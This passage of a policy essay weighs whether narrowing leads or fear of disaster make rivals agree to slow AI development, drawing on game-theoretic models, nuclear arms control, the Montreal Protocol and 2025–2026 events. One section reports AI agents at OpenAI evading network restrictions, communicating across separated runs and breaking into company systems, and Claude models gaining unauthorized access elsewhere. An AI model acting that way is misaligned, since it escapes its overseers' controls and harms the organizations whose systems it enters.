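The result also depends on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. The payoffs assume milder risks than the takeoff scenario behind the rest of the model, in which a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so threatening to restart it would not deter the rival. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.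 If a race carries only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but pausing is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

A pause is therefore easiest to enforce when racing is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that nobody would retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, greater danger always means that rivals can keep holding back even if hidden advances take longer to discover.

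### More than two parties

Adding parties raises some verification costs much faster than others. The cost of cameras, power meters and resident inspectors depends on how many data centers need watching, regardless of who owns them, and one inspectorate can report its findings to every party. Other costs arise between each pair of rivals, because each party may want its own proof that every other party is complying and has secrets to protect from each of them. Two parties form one pair, six form 15 and ten form 45.

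To extend Gan's example, suppose that a country pays 27m to monitor one rival. If a third country joins and each monitors the other two, each country's cost doubles to 54m. The window they need also doubles, to 13.8 months, which is longer than the baseline follower would take to catch up. The third country would therefore prevent an agreement unless its restraint made the pause worth much more to the others. If a single inspectorate monitors everyone instead, and each country pays for the monitoring of its own sites, each country's cost stays at 27m however many join.

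The usual model for a shared inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party might avoid the conflict between transparency and security, since it could report only whether a state is complying. But each state has to believe that the inspectorate is impartial and that no rival has infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. A larger group has more potential infiltrators, since each member of a group of ten faces nine other intelligence services.

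Who counts as a party therefore matters as much as the number of developers. Three American companies and three Chinese ones form 15 pairs of rivals, but only two governments have to satisfy each other. Each government can inspect its own companies without exposing them to a foreign power. A new developer in either country adds sites to watch. A developer in a third country also adds another government, with its own secrets and doubts about the others.

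The pair that is hardest to monitor may also increase the burden on other members. If every member has to accept the same level of monitoring, that level must suit the shortest response window in the group. Members that are far behind could then face checks designed for two near equals. An agreement could avoid this by varying the checks. The draft treaty would vary them by site, with closer monitoring of large data centers that were previously used to train frontier models.

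False alarms also become more likely as the number of parties grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that every discovery is genuine. Suppose instead that each party has a 1 percent chance per month of setting off a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 21 percent with two parties and 70 percent with ten, and each could restart the race.

A model of two countries also cannot show how a group would respond to a violation. The honest member in Gan's game restarts its own program, but nine honest members would have to decide which of them should restart and who should bear the added risk. The model also leaves out countries that never join. Daley expects a working agreement between the United States and China to need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. A country outside the agreement could advance openly, so better inspections of the members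 would not slow it down. Control over the few companies that make advanced chips might slow it down, unless it already had enough chips.

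## What happened when leads narrowed

The models disagree about whether a narrower lead makes rivals more willing to hold back, and the record of what states and companies have done provides a rough check. A narrower lead could change a party's stakes (what it gains by winning or loses by coming second), its fear of a disaster that would hit everyone, or the number of parties that have to agree. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats stakes and fear separately. In its model, two countries have a strong incentive to hurry while the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, and cooperation becomes more stable when those risks are greater. Rivals might therefore start cooperating because the advantage of being first shrank or because the perceived risks grew. Only a smaller advantage would support the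 view that diffusion helps.

### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The authority would send inspectors to look for secret work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up before inspections began, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

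The American nuclear monopoly made it hard to agree on the order of disarmament. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own program while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet terms would have required the United States to give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. But the monopoly may also have made Baruch's offer possible, since only a country with a comfortable lead could propose to give up its bombs in stages.

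The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on an American design that its spies had obtained. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. The United States responded by expanding its weapons program. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by 1960 the American arsenal had grown from about 170 warheads to more than 18,000.

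### Arms limits near parity

Agreements came later. The warhead counts below are rounded from estimates that Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 9 | 0 |
| 1963 | Hotline and partial test ban | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30,000 | 9,000 |
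| 1972 | First limits on strategic arms | 27,000 | 14,000 |

In 1963, the United States still had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so parity in numbers cannot explain the first agreements. Fear is a better explanation, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war the previous October. The American lead also mattered less than it might appear, because a few of the Soviet Union's 4,000 warheads could have destroyed the largest American cities.

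The 1972 agreements are the better evidence for the view that equality helps. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each country to two small missile defense sites. Without good defenses, neither side could hope to strike first and survive the reply, so the treaty helped keep a modest lead in missiles from becoming decisive.

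The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. It had begun to put several on each one, aimed at different targets, and the Soviet Union had not. Neither side accepted a limit, the Soviet Union caught up within a few years, and both added thousands of warheads over the next decade. This fits the rule that a favorite refuses a truce, but it also means that the two countries mainly limited weapons they no longer needed more of.

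Stafford and Trager explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their arsenals in 1972. Once a country can destroy its rival even after suffering an attack, additional weapons gain it little. The race to build the first bomb was different, because almost all of the advantage came from finishing the bomb. Stafford and Trager expect a race to transformative AI to resemble that race more than the later competition over stockpiles. If they are right, the years from 1945 to 1949, which produced no agreement, are a closer parallel for AI than 1972.

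Much else had changed by 1972. In 1946, verification would have required foreign inspectors throughout a closed country. By 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the agreements relied on this. Stalin was dead, the Soviet Union had fought China on their border in 1969, and the Vietnam War had made Americans less willing to pay for a larger arsenal. Any of these changes could have made an agreement easier even if the United States had kept a larger lead.

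### Keeping the number of nuclear states small

As the United States and the Soviet Union became more equal, they worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960, President Kennedy warned in March 1963 of a large increase in nuclear states within a decade, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian technology helped persuade Egypt not to seek nuclear weapons and Ukraine to give up those it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

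The treaty is evidence that the superpowers thought it dangerous for more countries to get nuclear weapons, as opponents of diffusion would expect. The other nuclear powers were also so far behind that the two leaders could limit their own missiles without including them. Britain, France and China had only a few hundred warheads between them in 1972. AI followers that are only a few months behind would be harder to leave out of an agreement.

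Bomb-making also spreads less easily than AI methods do. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large and expensive. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for an AI developer.

### How the ozone treaty won over nearly two hundred countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a large group can agree on restraint. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays but damaged the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed it, and rich members had to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

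A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a few governments could control most of the supply. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986, American producers and users accepted the idea of international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American companies alone. The main producers also had something else to sell. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

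Restraint also cost far less than the harm it would prevent. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. It did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

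Other countries had less to gain, and a free rider could have built new factories to supply the countries that stayed out. The treaty's trade measures discouraged this. Members had to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing certain products that contained CFCs. Suppose a country saves 10 units by staying out but loses 0.2 units of trade for each country that joins. It stays out if there are 20 members, because it loses only 4 units, and joins if there are 60, because staying out would lose it 12. When many countries are in this position, they face a stag hunt, in which each wants to join once enough others have. The treaty therefore took effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it.

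Growing demand for refrigerators in China and India could have supported large new CFC industries. Both countries held out despite trade measures until 1990, when the rich members agreed to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty weakens the argument that large numbers prevent agreement, but it is a poor test of what happens when leads narrow. CFCs had been on sale since the 1930s, and no government thought that making more of them would let it dominate its rivals. Fear of ozone loss probably mattered more than equality between countries. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, although researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused it when the first countries signed.

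Members also had plenty of time to catch cheats. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose unexpectedly after 2012. Atmospheric scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so it could survive a response that took six years. In Gan's main example, a pause in AI development fails if the response window is shorter than about seven months.

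### How Washington responded to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025, is a more direct test because it suddenly narrowed the apparent American lead. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that limits on chip sales to China had become even more important. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the government to tighten them. In April the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July.

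Also in July, the White House published its action plan, "Winning the Race," which compared the contest over AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson found the same language in both parties. Republican Senator Ted Cruz wanted to "outrace" China instead of regulating American developers as Europe does. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

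After R1, American leaders seem to have concluded that their remaining advantage in computing power was more valuable. If they had concluded that nobody could hold a lead for long, they should have become less interested in racing. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Spillover thus strengthened the case for preventing convergence, partly by raising the fear of losing, which encourages racing, unlike the fear of a shared disaster, which encourages restraint.

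But R1 did not start the policy of racing. Trump revoked President Biden's safety reporting rules for AI developers on the day DeepSeek released the model. He ordered the action plan three days later, before Nvidia's shares fell. The administration might have published much the same plan without R1. The plan also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, so the White House was not trying to stop diffusion in general.

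### Why company heads asked for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, twenty months after R1, Amodei urged the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The agents also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After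 OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. Both of his reasons concern danger, and neither implies that a lead had become less valuable. AI that speeds up AI research would make a lead more valuable. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the perceived risk of haste had risen, but the advantage of being first had probably not fallen.

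Narrow leads may still have influenced the form of the appeal, since a company with close rivals has good reason to ask that everyone slow down together. But the leading American laboratories had been close for some time without making such a request, so closeness alone cannot explain why it came in September. Danger had also led to some restraint in August, when OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of concerns about hacking (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

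The same article describes a wave of public and congressional anger that week, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Company heads might have wanted to influence the rules Congress was likely to write. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy asked the government to test frontier models, block unsafe ones and stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. The company therefore wanted domestic restraint and a longer lead over China, in line with Amodei's view that a lead permits caution. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Such motives are hard to rule out, since a slower race would benefit a company already near the front.

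### What six companies signed

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had until December 31 to set up the safety teams and hire the outside auditors they had promised.

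The accord came closest to the easiest part of Amodei's plan. He had proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then joint limits on speed among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. The accord did not limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump supported building more data centers on the same day.

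The lack of a speed limit is consistent with close rivals being unable to risk losing time, but there are other possible explanations. Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to the other companies and would lose sales if they slowed down. The White House might also have refused any limit on speed, whatever the companies wanted. Its action plan had made winning the race the goal, and a limit on American companies would have helped Chinese companies, which the accord excluded, to catch up.

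### What the United States and China discussed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold further exchanges about the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

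The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the agreement more specifically in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

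China had already taken this position in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI three days after the American action plan appeared. A country with far fewer chips has an interest in rules that bind the leader, and the leader has an interest in refusing them. This fits the rule that the side expected to win rejects a truce, but it is weak evidence for that rule because Trump also opposed most regulation of AI at home, where the balance with China was not the only consideration.

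Cooperation began before the lead narrowed. In November 2024, two months before R1, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more decisions, but neither agreement requires a country to build less capable AI or to build it more slowly. Countries give up little by promising to keep humans involved if their armed forces intend to do so anyway. An incident channel can be useful even to countries that are racing, as the 1963 hotline was.

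### Britain's proposal

On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact." It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

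Burnham again cited danger as the reason, saying that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain's stakes also differ from those of the two leading countries. It has little chance of overtaking them, but a disaster would harm it too, so it has much to gain from common rules and little to give up. The same is true of most G20 members. Many countries may therefore agree on general principles fairly easily, but the result still depends on two governments, one of which had rejected global rules eleven days earlier.

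### What a handful of cases can settle

Each of these cases differs from AI in some important way. In most of them, the lead, the fear and the means of verification changed at about the same time, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. The choice of cases also matters, because including more naval races might make narrow leads look more dangerous than the nuclear treaties do. Before the First World War, for example, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made the older ships in every navy obsolete, including those in Britain's own much larger fleet. This greatly narrowed Britain's lead over Germany. Germany sped up its building program, Britain responded with eight new battleships in 1909, and the two countries never agreed on a limit.

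The Soviet test of 1949 and the release of R1 are perhaps the most informative cases, because in both the lead narrowed suddenly, before much else could change. Both times the United States tried to get further ahead. The main steps toward restraint came after frightening events: the Cuban missile crisis, the discovery of the ozone hole, and the incident at OpenAI. This suggests that fear of disaster does more to start cooperation than a narrowing lead does.

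Even that conclusion is tentative, because neither case shows how a leader behaves once it has lost hope of staying ahead. The United States still had a large advantage in bombs and factories in 1949 and in chips in 2025, and both times it could reasonably hope to keep its lead. The 1972 agreements come closest, but by then the two countries had also had ten years to learn from the Cuban missile crisis, and they had satellites that could count each other's missiles.
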